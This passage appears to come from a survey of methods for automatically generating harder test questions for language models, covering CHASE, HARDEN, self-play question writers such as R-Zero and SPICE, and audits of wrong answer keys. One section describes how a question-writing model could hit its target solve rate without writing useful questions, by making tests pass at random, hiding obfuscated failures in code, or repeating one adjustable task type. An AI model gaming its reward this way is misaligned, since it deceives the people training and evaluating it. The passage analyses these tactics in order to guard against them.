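The document version instead hides the answer by spreading it over several documents and including others on similar topics. If a student in New York asks how to refuse a rent increase, for example, an irrelevant document might explain how to raise the rent for a subtenant. The question writer produces the answer before the documents, and a second model checks that the irrelevant documents do not contain any part of the answer.

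The table gives accuracy for six of the fifteen models. GSM8K is a standard set of school word problems.

| Answering model | GSM8K | CHASE mathematics | CHASE documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.8% | 65.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 64.2% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 59.8% | 55.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 92.7% | 59.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.2% | 48.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 32.2% | 25.2% |

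GPT-4o-mini solved 242 (48.4 percent) of the final 500 mathematics problems it had written, but much of that drop comes from a filter. To make the set harder, Patel and colleagues discarded about three-quarters of the problems the model could solve. If the 242 are the remaining quarter, it had solved about 970 of roughly 1,230 problems before the filter, or 79 percent, which is close to the rate expected from accumulated mistakes.

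CHASE still produces harder problems, with fewer errors, than simply asking a model for them. Patel and colleagues asked a model to make school problems more complicated and filtered the results in the same proportion as for CHASE. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 82 and 89 percent on these problems, about 20 to 30 points higher than on CHASE. Of the directly requested problems, 34 out of 100 had errors, while a manual check of CHASE found 7 errors per 100 in mathematics, 6 in the document questions and 3 in a programming version.

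Some models that had scored similarly on other tests scored very differently on CHASE, and some even changed order. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, Mistral Large 2 led Gemini 1.5 Pro by 92.1 to 84.1 percent. On CHASE's programming problems, where a model has to find the useful functions among about a hundred irrelevant ones, Gemini led by 38.2 to 5.0 percent. Patel and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to the amount of text, so they kept the questions the same and added more irrelevant documents or code. Accuracy fell steadily for all four models tested. This is better evidence of a specific weakness than the low scores themselves, because only the length of the material changed.

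None of the fifteen models did well on the shared question set, so the questions were not hard only for GPT-4o-mini. As with AutoBencher, the averages do not measure how much the models' failures overlapped.

### Starting from a hypothesis

Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, tried to identify a model's weakness before writing problems. They tested Llama 3.3 70B five times on every problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept those it failed every time, which excludes most failures due to bad luck.

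GPT-4.1 mini then proposed hypotheses about these failures, for example, that Llama is likely to fail on problems involving modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). A program scored each hypothesis by how much of the data agreed with it. Llama itself wrote new problems to fit the best hypotheses, and three stronger models supplied the answer keys. The researchers removed flawed problems, then checked the remaining answers by hand.

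The researchers repeated this with five lists of mathematical concepts, from very coarse to fine, and tested the two highest-scoring hypotheses from each list. Llama's usual accuracy on MATH is 77 percent.

| List of concepts | Best hypothesis | Solve rate | Solve rate for second-best hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very coarse | Geometry combined with algebra | 70% | 90% |
| Coarse | Modular arithmetic, divisibility and integer properties | 45% | 60% |
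| Medium | Evaluating and composing functions | 90% | 95% |
| Fine | Evaluating functions and basic transformations | 55% | 95% |
| Earlier published list | Calculation and conversion | 90% | 95% |

On all five lists, the hypothesis that fitted the failures better also produced the harder problems. This would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, so the pattern is probably real. But each figure comes from only 20 problems, and two of the five differences are just one problem each. The fall to 45 percent is more convincing. If Llama's true solve rate on those problems were 77 percent, it would score that low on a given set about once in 500 tries, and the worst of ten sets would be that low about once in 50.

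Six of the ten hypotheses led to problems that were easier for Llama than those in MATH. One reason may be how the program scored the hypotheses. Fu and colleagues describe running it on the problems Llama failed. If it was given none that Llama solved, any common topic would score well, including topics on which Llama usually succeeds. The naive Bayes classifier in the knowledge-graph game avoided this by counting right answers as well as wrong ones.

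A hypothesis about why a model fails is more informative than a low score, but only if it is true. The results for functions call for caution, because two hypotheses were about almost the same concept, yet Llama solved 90 percent of the problems for one and 55 percent of those for the other. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of a failure might instead be the wording, the length of the solution or another skill that the problem requires. They tested only Llama on the new problems, so the weakness in modular arithmetic could be specific to Llama or common to many models.

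### Evolving harder versions of existing questions

*HARDEN* (Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) returns to AddSent's approach of changing the passage but keeping the answer. It uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and an evolutionary search instead of grammar rules.

The researchers took 200 questions from each of three professional tests. FinQA questions require calculations from financial reports. PubMedQA contains research questions about medical abstracts, to be answered yes, no or maybe. In ContractNLI, the task is to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The answering models were three sizes of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

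Before the search, Claude studies the questions and lists about ten realistic ways to complicate them, such as adding similar rows to a table or moving a fact into a footnote. It also writes a set of criteria for realism, based on outside sources. The search then treats each question separately:

1. Claude writes eleven variants of the question's input, each following one of the listed ways.
2. Three separate calls to Claude judge whether a variant still contains everything needed to reach the recorded answer, and three more judge whether it looks realistic. A variant needs a majority in both votes. Ordinary code checks that the format is intact.
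3. The answering model attempts each surviving variant ten times. The program discards any variant that the model fails every time, and keeps the five with the lowest solve rates.
4. The hardest of these becomes the starting point for the next round.
5. After four rounds, the program keeps the hardest variant if it is harder than the original. Otherwise the original stays in the set.

The table gives accuracy averaged over the three Qwen models. The middle column shows accuracy after a single rewrite by Claude, which could search the web but never saw how the answering model did. If a rewrite failed the checks, the original question was used.

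| Test | Original questions | Single rewrite | HARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 72.6% | 70.3% | 56.5% |
| PubMedQA | 76.9% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| ContractNLI | 71.6% | 71.9% | 56.0% |

Kumaran and colleagues report an average reduction of 22.7 percent and a maximum of 49.9 percent. Both figures are percentage points, but they use different baselines. The average is the drop from scores on the original questions. The maximum is the difference between the middle-sized Qwen's PubMedQA scores with the single rewrite (83.4 percent) and with HARDEN (33.5 percent). That model scored 77.7 percent on the original questions, so its drop from there was 44.2 points, the largest of any model on any test.

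The single rewrite is a weak baseline because it gets one attempt without feedback, while HARDEN can try 44 variants of a question and use the answering model's results. Comparing HARDEN with the hardest valid question from 44 independent rewrites by Claude would have shown how much the evolution adds to plain trial and error.

Luck can also make a variant look hard. Suppose the model's true solve rate is 90 percent on all 44 variants of a question. With ten attempts at each, the model will almost certainly score 70 percent or below on at least one variant. If the final scores reuse the attempts that guided the search, part of the reported drop is due to luck, and scoring the variants on new attempts would remove that part.

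#### Whether the answers stayed correct

Excluding variants that the model always fails is an easy way to filter out wrong answer keys, since a model will usually fail every time if the key is wrong. This works much better for FinQA, where a lucky calculation is unlikely, than for the other two tests. With three possible labels, a model guessing at random would match even a wrong key at least once in ten attempts 98 percent of the time.

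The PubMedQA result therefore depends heavily on Claude's judgement that the answer has not changed, and Claude also wrote the variants. On the questions that HARDEN made harder, the middle-sized Qwen's accuracy fell from 92.1 to 29.9 percent. Its ten answers to a question were on average about as mixed as a three-to-one split between two labels, so it was not guessing evenly among the three. The new text either drew the model towards a wrong label or, in some cases, changed which label was right.

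There is little evidence of how accurate the check is. On 21 FinQA pairs that two of the researchers had labelled, it was right 18 times, and it accepted 2 of the 17 changes that had invalidated the answer. There was no such test for PubMedQA. Paid participants with relevant jobs were little help, since they accepted 39 of 40 changed questions, including 19 of the 20 that the check had rejected.

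#### What the variants reveal

One ContractNLI example shows a weakness with little doubt about the correct answer. Claude added formal opening clauses and addresses to a confidentiality agreement and left the working clauses unchanged. The added text does not address whether a party must return or destroy information when the agreement ends, so the right label is still "not mentioned". The largest Qwen model gave that label ten times out of ten before the change and three times after it. Irrelevant text had also misled the reading models of 2017.

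HARDEN searched separately against each of the three Qwen models, so they ended up with different sets of questions. Kumaran and colleagues did not measure whether variants that defeat one model also defeat another. But the search put equal effort into each model, so the number of harder variants it found can be compared. On FinQA, it found a harder variant for 126 of 200 questions against the smallest Qwen and for only 61 against the largest. On ContractNLI, the numbers were 95 and 62. On PubMedQA, they were 121 and 122, so the largest model was no more resistant than the smallest.

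## Question writers rewarded for a target solve rate, 2025–2026

HARDEN finds harder versions of particular questions, but the search doesn't make Claude any better at writing them, because nothing inside the model changes. Reinforcement learning does change the question writer. Perez and colleagues used it in 2022 to reward questions that drew offensive replies. From 2025, several groups began to reward questions according to how often the answering model solved them. The training goes in rounds:

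1. The question writer, a language model, writes a batch of questions.
2. The answering model, which these papers call the solver, tries each question several times, often eight or ten.
3. A program marks the attempts and calculates the solve rate.
4. A formula turns the solve rate into a reward.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the question writer so that it becomes more likely to write questions like those with above-average rewards, and less likely to write questions like the rest.
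6. The answering model trains on the questions too, and the next round begins.

Most of these researchers generate questions to train a better answering model. The usual training algorithm compares right and wrong attempts at a question, so the model learns nothing from questions it always solves or always fails. Testers have a similar reason to avoid such questions, since by the information formula they provide almost no information about ability. The reward formulas can therefore also be used to set a test's difficulty.

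### Four reward formulas

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write and answer questions about short computer programs. As question writer, the model might write a program that sorts a list and drops the first item, along with a list to run it on. As answering model, it has to work out the output without running the program. Python then runs the program to produce a reliable answer key. The question writer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solve rate, but the reward is zero when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

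In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model that uses a search engine. The question writer starts from an answer, such as a person's name, searches for related facts, and writes a question that leads to that answer. The reward is again 1 − p, but without the exception, so a question that the answering model never solves earns the full reward. This reward alone would favour nonsense, so Lu and colleagues give the answering model the pages that the question writer found and discard the question if the model can't get the recorded answer from them.

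A question writer can still get around this check. After reading five biographies, it can ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer from those biographies but hopeless to answer by searching all of Wikipedia. To discourage such questions, Lu and colleagues mixed four unrelated documents in with the pages.

The trained model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, averaged 49.5 percent on three tests of general knowledge without the check and 58.5 percent with it. Adding the four unrelated documents raised the average to 60.0 percent, but with seven it was 57.8 percent, probably because the extra documents confused the answering model and led it to reject good questions.

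Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, worked with mathematics and gave the two parts to separate copies of the same model. The reward is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|

which is highest at a solve rate of one half and falls in a straight line on both sides.

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the question writer has a document open that the answering model can't see, much as AutoBencher's question writer did. The answer key comes from the document. The reward depends on the variance of the right and wrong results, p(1 − p), which is also the information formula without the discrimination a:

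reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The variance reaches 0.25 at a solve rate of one half, where the exponent is zero and the reward is 1.

| Method | Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 1 − p, but 0 at both extremes | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Search Self-play | 1 − p | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 1 minus twice the distance of p from 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
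| SPICE | Based on the variance | 0.04 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero and R-Zero give the question writer no reward for an unsolved question, and SPICE gives almost none. Only Search Self-play rewards unsolved questions, so it depends heavily on its check of each question.

The reward formulas can train a question writer towards different levels of difficulty. Suppose a batch contains four questions, which the answering model solves in eight, six, four and two of eight attempts. Absolute Zero's rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.375, so training most strongly favours questions like the last one. R-Zero's are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.5, so training favours the question solved four times and neither encourages nor discourages those solved twice or six times. SPICE's are 0.04, 0.82, 1 and 0.82, which average 0.67. The last three questions are all above that average,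 so training mainly discourages the question solved every time.

All of these formulas reward a wider range of solve rates than the 50 to 52 percent band in the knowledge-graph game. For example, SPICE gives a reward of 0.99 to a question that the model solves in three of eight attempts, almost the same as the reward for four.

The training makes questions harder. Liu and colleagues froze an early version of the answering model and tested it on questions from successively later versions of the question writer. The answering model's solve rate fell from 55 to 35 percent. One document gave the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the question writer generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the document states. Later it generated one about a fictional alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. Answering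 that question requires using similar triangles to calculate the distance to the star.

### A vote instead of an answer key

R-Zero gets its answer key from a vote rather than from a document, search engine or Python program. The answering model tries each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the key, called a pseudo-label. The p in R-Zero's reward is the share of attempts that agree with this answer.

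The reward therefore measures how much the model's answers disagree with each other. If five of the ten attempts give 12, the question earns the full reward whether or not 12 is correct. A question like the one about the capital of Georgia could also earn the full reward, if five attempts said Atlanta and five said Tbilisi. No question can get a reward of zero for being too hard, because even if all ten answers differ, one of them counts as the winner, so p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

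After training the question writer, Huang and colleagues have it write 8,000 questions and keep those on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree. They point out that very low agreement often means the question is unclear or the vote unreliable, so the filter also checks quality. It seems to help, since the answering model's average on three tests of general reasoning fell from 31.2 to 26.7 percent without it. But an ambiguous question can still pass the filter if the attempts split evenly between two readings.

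To see how the questions changed, Huang and colleagues took 200 from each of three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the truth.

| Questions from | Accuracy of the model they were written for | Accuracy of the model from the end of round 1 | Pseudo-labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0% | 59.0% | 79% |
| Round 2 | 53.0% | 53.0% | 69% |
| Round 3 | 45.0% | 47.0% | 63% |

This controlled difficulty well. Each round's questions were harder for a fixed model than the last round's, and the model they were written for got about half of them right each time, though this was partly due to the filter. But the answer keys got steadily worse. Their measured accuracy fell from 79 to 63 percent, a drop more than three times its standard error, so it is not just chance. GPT-4o probably made more mistakes of its own on the harder questions, which would make the pseudo-labels look worse than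 they were.

On a test with such keys, a model that answered every round-three question correctly would score only about 63 percent, while a model that made the same mistakes as the voter could score higher. Keys of this quality may be tolerable for training, where many small errors can average out, but they are useless for comparing strong models.

Even for training, the gains eventually shrank. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved its average on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 percent over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The 0.6-billion-parameter version peaked after the first round. Wrong answer keys are an obvious possible cause, but these results alone do not show that they caused the decline.

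Generated questions can get harder without their answer keys getting worse. In *D²Evo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the question writer a real question of medium difficulty, with its solution, as an example for each new question. Over three rounds, the original 4-billion-parameter model's failure rate on the new questions rose from 58 to 74 percent, while the share of answer keys (pseudo-labels) that matched GPT-5.2's answers rose from 64.5 to 76.5 percent. The same final version of the answering model voted on the keys for all three sets, so the improvement came from the questions and not from a better voter. GPT-5.2's answers still differed from almost a quarter of the keys in the last round.

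### Conflicting evidence on the best target

Liu and colleagues compared the reward formulas within SPICE, changing nothing else in the system. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with each formula. Its average score on eleven tests was 40.7 percent with the Absolute Zero reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with the variance reward. A simpler rule, which gives the same reward to every question that is solved sometimes but not always, produced 41.4. On this evidence, aiming for a solve rate of one half works better than rewarding failure.

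Three of the four overall scores, however, do not match the separate averages that Liu and colleagues give for the seven mathematics tests and the four general ones. Recalculated from those averages, the Absolute Zero reward scores 41.9, R-Zero's 44.1 and the variance reward 44.9. The order is the same, but the variance reward's lead over R-Zero's shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.8. Each formula has only one score, with no repeated runs to show how much it would vary by chance. R-Zero's reward and the variance reward also both peak at a solve rate of one half, so the gap between them does not show which target is best.

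Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, made the opposite swap. They replaced Absolute Zero's 1 − p reward with one that peaks at one half, and final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent. They conclude that R-Zero's success must come from other parts of the system. They tested only Absolute Zero, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Differences in the answer keys may explain the conflict. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the key, so a question with a low solve rate is usually just hard. In SPICE, the question writer takes the key from a document that the answering model cannot see. A low solve rate there can also mean that the question leaves out essential information or that the key is wrong, and a reward of 1 − p would encourage such questions. Nobody has tested this explanation. An easy test would be to add a known share of wrong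 keys to Absolute Zero and see whether that changes which reward works better.

The reward may also matter less than either experiment suggests. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the solve rate from the question writer's reward and rewarded it only for valid questions. The answering model ended up almost as good. Wei and colleagues think the solve rate is a weak and noisy signal because a single number reveals little about what made a question difficult. They also put the standard error of comparisons on one of their main tests at about 2 points, which is as large as the effect Chae and colleagues found.

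These experiments all measured how good the answering model became, but not whether the questions separated strong models from weak ones, which a tester would want to know.

### How the number of attempts sets the target

Wei and colleagues trained a model to break and repair software. It writes questions by removing or reverting code in a real project and weakening the tests that would reveal the damage. It answers them by trying to repair the code, given what the original tests require. Automatic checks confirm that the damage is real and that the original tests detect it.

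The reward is −1 if the checks fail, −0.8 if all eight repair attempts succeed or all eight fail, and 1 − 1.8p otherwise, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The formula rewards low solve rates, but a question with a very low solve rate usually gets the −0.8 penalty because eight attempts can't reliably distinguish that rate from zero. If the true rate is 1 percent, all eight attempts fail 92 percent of the time.

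So the question writer does best with some margin. If p now stands for the true solve rate, the expected reward for a valid question works out as

expected reward = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term covers the chance, (1 − p)⁸, that all eight attempts fail, in which case the reward is −0.8 instead of 1, a loss of 1.8. The expected reward peaks when (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, a solve rate of 26 percent. Wei and colleagues put the peak at around 20 percent, but the difference hardly matters because the curve is so flat near the peak. The expected reward is 0.34 at 20 percent, 0.37 at 26 percent and 0.36 at 30 percent, but only 0.09 at 50 percent.

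Absolute Zero's expected reward with eight attempts is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which also peaks at a solve rate of 26 percent. The peak moves to 17 percent with sixteen attempts and 6 percent with 64. A tester who used this reward and ran more attempts just to measure the solve rate more precisely would end up with a much harder test. A formula symmetrical around one half, like the one in SPICE, doesn't have this problem.

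### Useless questions that hit the target

Wei and colleagues describe two ways that a capable enough question writer can reach the target solve rate without writing any questions worth answering.

The first is to make success random. If the question writer controls the tests that judge a repair, it can add one that passes 26 percent of the time whatever the answering model does. Requiring the tests to give consistent results doesn't help much, because the question writer can make the outcome depend on the exact text of the repair. The same repair then always gets the same result, but different repairs pass or fail effectively at random. If the question writer can't change the tests, it can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that nobody can find it. The answering model can learn nothing from such questions, and its best response is to do nothing.

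An ordinary quiz question can have the same flaw. Suppose a question asks which whole number from one to four its author has in mind, and the correct answer is three. Any model that guesses at random has a 25 percent chance of being right, however strong or weak it is. Absolute Zero's formula would give this question a reward of about 0.75, more than it would give a good question that the model solves half the time. In item response theory, the question has zero discrimination, so it provides no information about ability, whatever its solve rate.

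Wei and colleagues call the other method tunnel vision. The question writer finds one kind of task with adjustable difficulty and writes only that kind. In long multiplication, for example, it can add digits until the solve rate reaches the target, then add more whenever the answering model improves. It can also chain moderately easy tasks together, as CHASE does, and adjust the length of the chain.

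These questions are valid, their answer keys are correct, and they would rank models properly by their skill at multiplication. But a score of 26 percent on such a test doesn't measure ability in history, reading or any other kind of mathematics, and the tester couldn't detect this problem from the solve rate. The earlier chatbot test by Perez and colleagues had roughly the same problem, because many of its questions were about being invisible.

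Wei and colleagues present both strategies as theoretical and note that a question writer with no awareness of its situation might never find them. They recommend basing the questions on large and varied real material, and stopping the training before the question writer strays far from its original instructions. R-Zero instead lowers the reward for questions that share too much wording with others in the same batch. The answering model averaged 49.1 percent in mathematics with this penalty and 45.8 percent without it. Comparing wording should catch a hundred multiplication questions that differ only in their numbers, but it could easily miss a hundred word problems that use the same multiplication in different stories.

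### Rewarding disagreement between models

Every reward described so far depends on one answering model, and an obvious improvement is to use several. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) added a second term to R-Zero's reward, based on whether three answering models disagree. Two are the same trained version of Qwen3 run at different temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is), and the third is Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

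Each model answers the question ten times, and its most common answer becomes its vote. The disagreement term is the entropy of the three votes, a standard measure of how spread out they are, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 when all three agree, 0.58 when only two agree, and 1 when all three differ.

Measuring disagreement between models can find questions that would look easy if only one model were tested. Suppose both versions of Qwen give the same answer in all ten attempts, and Llama gives a different answer in all ten. R-Zero's reward would be zero for any one of these models because each always gives the same answer, but the disagreement term is 0.58.

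After training on the resulting questions, the answering model averaged 45.7 percent on three sets of competition mathematics, compared with 44.4 for R-Zero. On GSM8K, which contains school word problems, it scored 89.4 percent, compared with 90.0. The improvement is weak evidence for the new reward. The comparison model had apparently finished only one round of R-Zero, while the new method followed that round with another round of question writing and training. A second ordinary round of R-Zero would have been a fairer comparison. The differences are also small, since a 1.2-point gain on MATH-500 is six of its 500 problems.

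A more basic problem is that the reward includes no way to check whether any of the models' answers is right. The disagreement term is highest when three models give three different answers, which is quite likely when a question has no correct answer.

### Ask-E: one right and one wrong

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses two answering models and counts a question as successful if exactly one of them answers it correctly.

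This addresses a weakness of all single-model targets, which cannot reveal a question's discrimination. Two models of known ability are enough to work it out. In the two-parameter model of item response theory, subtracting one model's equation from the other's removes the difficulty and leaves

a = [log(P₁ / (1 − P₁)) − log(P₂ / (1 − P₂))] / (ability₁ − ability₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' solve rates. If the models are two units apart in ability and solve a question 73 and 27 percent of the time, a is about 1. If they solve it 55 and 45 percent of the time, a is only 0.2. For the question about the number in its author's mind, both solve rates are 25 percent and a is zero.

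Ask-E doesn't estimate these numbers. It gives the question writer a pair of models and one chance to tell them apart:

1. The program picks two answering models.
2. In each of four rounds, the question writer asks both models a mathematics question and sees a short summary of each reply.
3. It writes a final question, based on what it has learned about the pair.
4. Both models answer the final question once.
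5. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers it three times. If the three answers agree, they become the answer key. If not, the session doesn't count as a success.
6. The question writer succeeds if exactly one of the two models matches the key. It doesn't matter which.

Pratt and colleagues used twenty answering models, which make 190 pairs. Seventeen were open models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and three were versions of Google's Gemini Flash. Each question writer faced every pair ten times, making 1,900 sessions per writer.

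| Question writer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.2% |

If the sessions are independent, the standard error of each rate is about 1 point, which is small enough to establish Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead but too large to rank the next two models. The three answers used for the answer key disagreed in fewer than 1 percent of sessions, so unstable keys explain very few of the failures.

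The weaker question writers failed mostly by writing questions so easy that both models solved them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one model in the pair was small and the other large, since a wide range of difficulty lies between what each can solve. It did worst with two strong models, because a question that separates them has to be very hard and fall within a narrow range of difficulty. When both models were small, it tended to write questions that neither could solve.

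A question writer might have achieved some of these successes by always writing questions of the same difficulty, if that difficulty happened to separate many pairs. Pratt and colleagues tested for this by giving the questions written for one weak pair and one strong pair to a separate small model and comparing its failure rates. The best question writers wrote much harder questions for the strong pair, while the less capable ones wrote questions of about the same difficulty for both.

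#### How much luck counts

Because each model answers the final question only once, luck has a large influence on the result. If the two models' attempts are independent, the chance of success is

P₁(1 − P₂) + P₂(1 − P₁)

If one model solves a question 90 percent of the time and the other solves it 10 percent of the time, the question succeeds with a probability of 0.82. A question that both models solve half the time doesn't separate them at all, but it still succeeds with a probability of 0.5, which is higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's average.

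A question writer could exploit this with a hard yes-or-no question that Gemini 3.1 Pro can answer and both models have to guess at. The question about the number in its author's mind would usually fail, because Gemini 3.1 Pro would have to guess the same number three times. But a question about whether a very large number is prime might work against any pair of weak models. Giving each model several attempts and rewarding the gap between their solve rates would remove most of this advantage, but it would take several times as much compute.

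The answer key also depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini makes the same mistake three times, the program marks a correct answer as wrong, and a faulty question can appear to separate the models. Pratt and colleagues report that the results held up when they used other models for the key.

#### Learning to answer by learning to ask

Pratt and colleagues argue that writing a question for a precise level takes at least as much skill as answering it. If so, practice in writing questions should improve a model's answers. To test this, they trained Qwen3.5-4B to write questions for twelve small models, none better at mathematics than it was. They did not reward it for answering questions correctly. It supplied the answer keys itself, so that no stronger model could influence the training.

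The reward was 1 if exactly one model solved the question, 0.2 if both did and −0.2 if neither did. Pratt and colleagues found it useful to score questions that were too easy higher than those that were too hard, possibly because unclear questions tend to go unsolved. This is the reverse of Search Self-play's reward, and a sensible precaution when nobody checks the questions.

The share of successful questions rose in all three training runs, but the model's own answers improved much less. The table gives the model's average accuracy over eight attempts at each problem in four sets of competition mathematics.

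| Test | Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% | 44.9% |

Three of the four scores rose and one fell slightly. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, amounts to less than one problem out of 30, and the gain on IMO-AnswerBench to about four out of 400. The training may have helped a little, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

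## Checking whether the hardest generated questions are sound, 2025–2026

Even a perfect model will fail a question whose answer key is wrong. So a program that keeps the questions a model fails will keep nearly all the faulty questions in its pool and only a small part of the sound ones.

### Why failures collect faulty questions

Suppose 3 percent of a pool of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the answering model gets 90 percent of the sound ones right. It fails 97 of the 970 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, since its answers to those differ from the key whether they are right or wrong. Faulty questions therefore make up 24 percent of its 127 failures. A better model, which gets 99 percent of the sound questions right, fails about 10 of them, so the 30 faulty questions make up 76 percent of its failures.

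For a pool with a faulty share f, and a model with accuracy s on the sound questions,

faulty share of failures = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

| Accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions failed (of 970) | Faulty share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 24% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 76% |
| 99.9% | 0.97 | 97% |

If the share of wrong answer keys stays the same, the ratio of faulty to sound failures doubles each time the model's error rate halves. To keep faulty failures to at most a tenth of the total, the share of wrong keys has to fall in proportion to the model's error rate, from at most 1.1 percent of the pool when the model's accuracy is 90 percent to at most 0.11 percent when it is 99 percent.

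If the tester knows only the model's score on the whole test, the same result simplifies, and the share of failures that come from faulty questions is f / (1 − score). If 3 percent of the answer keys are wrong, faulty questions account for 15 percent of the failures of a model that scores 80 percent, and 60 percent of the failures of a model that scores 95 percent.

These calculations assume that a model never matches a wrong answer key. On multiple-choice questions it sometimes will, by luck or by making the same mistake as the question writer. If the model matched a quarter of the wrong keys, the shares in the first example would fall from 24 to 19 percent and from 76 to 70 percent. Those matches also raise the model's score, and checking only the failures won't find them.

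The faulty share of the pool can also grow as a question writer learns to write harder questions, as it did in R-Zero.

### The questions that nearly every model failed

Keeping only the questions that a whole panel of models fails should raise the share of faulty ones further, because almost every model will miss a question whose answer key is wrong, while few sound questions are hard enough to defeat the whole panel. Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *CARTE*, had people review questions selected this way. Their test covers the regions of France, on topics from dialects to transport. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 4,354 multiple-choice questions from French documents, each with one correct answer, three wrong ones and "I don't know". Two volunteers checked a quarter of them and judged 88.8 percent correct, 7.2 percent incorrect and 3.9 percent uncertain. Claude Opus 5 then screened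 the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts as examples, and 3,173 questions remained.

The researchers gave these questions to 32 open models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. On 190 of the questions, more than 90 percent of the models failed. Volunteers went back to those 190, looked up the answers, and rejected 41, or 22 percent, usually because the statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. They confirmed the other 149 as hard but sound.

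That is three times the share the volunteers judged incorrect in the first review, even though a filter had since removed many bad questions. The comparison is rough because volunteers in the first review often objected that a question concerned the whole of France, or another country, which does not necessarily make its answer key wrong. Nobody re-examined a sample of the easier questions as carefully, so the share of faulty questions in the rest of the test is unknown.

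Most of the 190 questions (149) were sound, as the formula would suggest for small models facing obscure facts. If a stronger panel solved 120 of those 149, the same 41 faulty questions would make up 59 percent of the 70 left unsolved.

Guessing alone doesn't explain why so many models failed. If 32 models guessed independently among the four real answers, three or fewer would be right on about 2.5 percent of the 3,173 questions, or roughly 80. So on most of the 190, the models must have chosen either "I don't know" or the same wrong option. A shared wrong answer can come from a common misconception, or from an error in the answer key when the models are right.

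### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known case, Humanity's Last Exam, uses questions that people wrote. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from questions by experts around the world, offering $500,000 in prizes for the best. A question went on to two rounds of human review only if leading models failed it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) records 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 reached human review. The public test has 2,500 questions.

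The screening step puts a heavy burden on the reviewers. If 5 percent of the attempts were faulty and all of those beat the models, faulty questions would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000 that reached review, or 27 percent.

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human review and AI analysis, it concluded that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the answers or showed them to be misleading. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The exam's makers reproduced part of the finding, said they hoped to revise the test continuously, and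 later launched a version they update with corrections and new questions.

#### Correcting the whole exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written explanation separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, to find cases where their answers disagreed sharply with the answer key. The researchers accepted 668 questions unchanged. For those that looked fixable, two teams of experts each proposed a correction, and a third group chose between the corrections or combined them. This process produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are unresolved because settling them would require specialist knowledge, an authoritative source or agreement among experts.

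One medical question described a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. In the original answer key, the damage was in the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

The table gives accuracy on the questions without images, averaged over five attempts. The last two columns cover only the questions whose text or answer changed.

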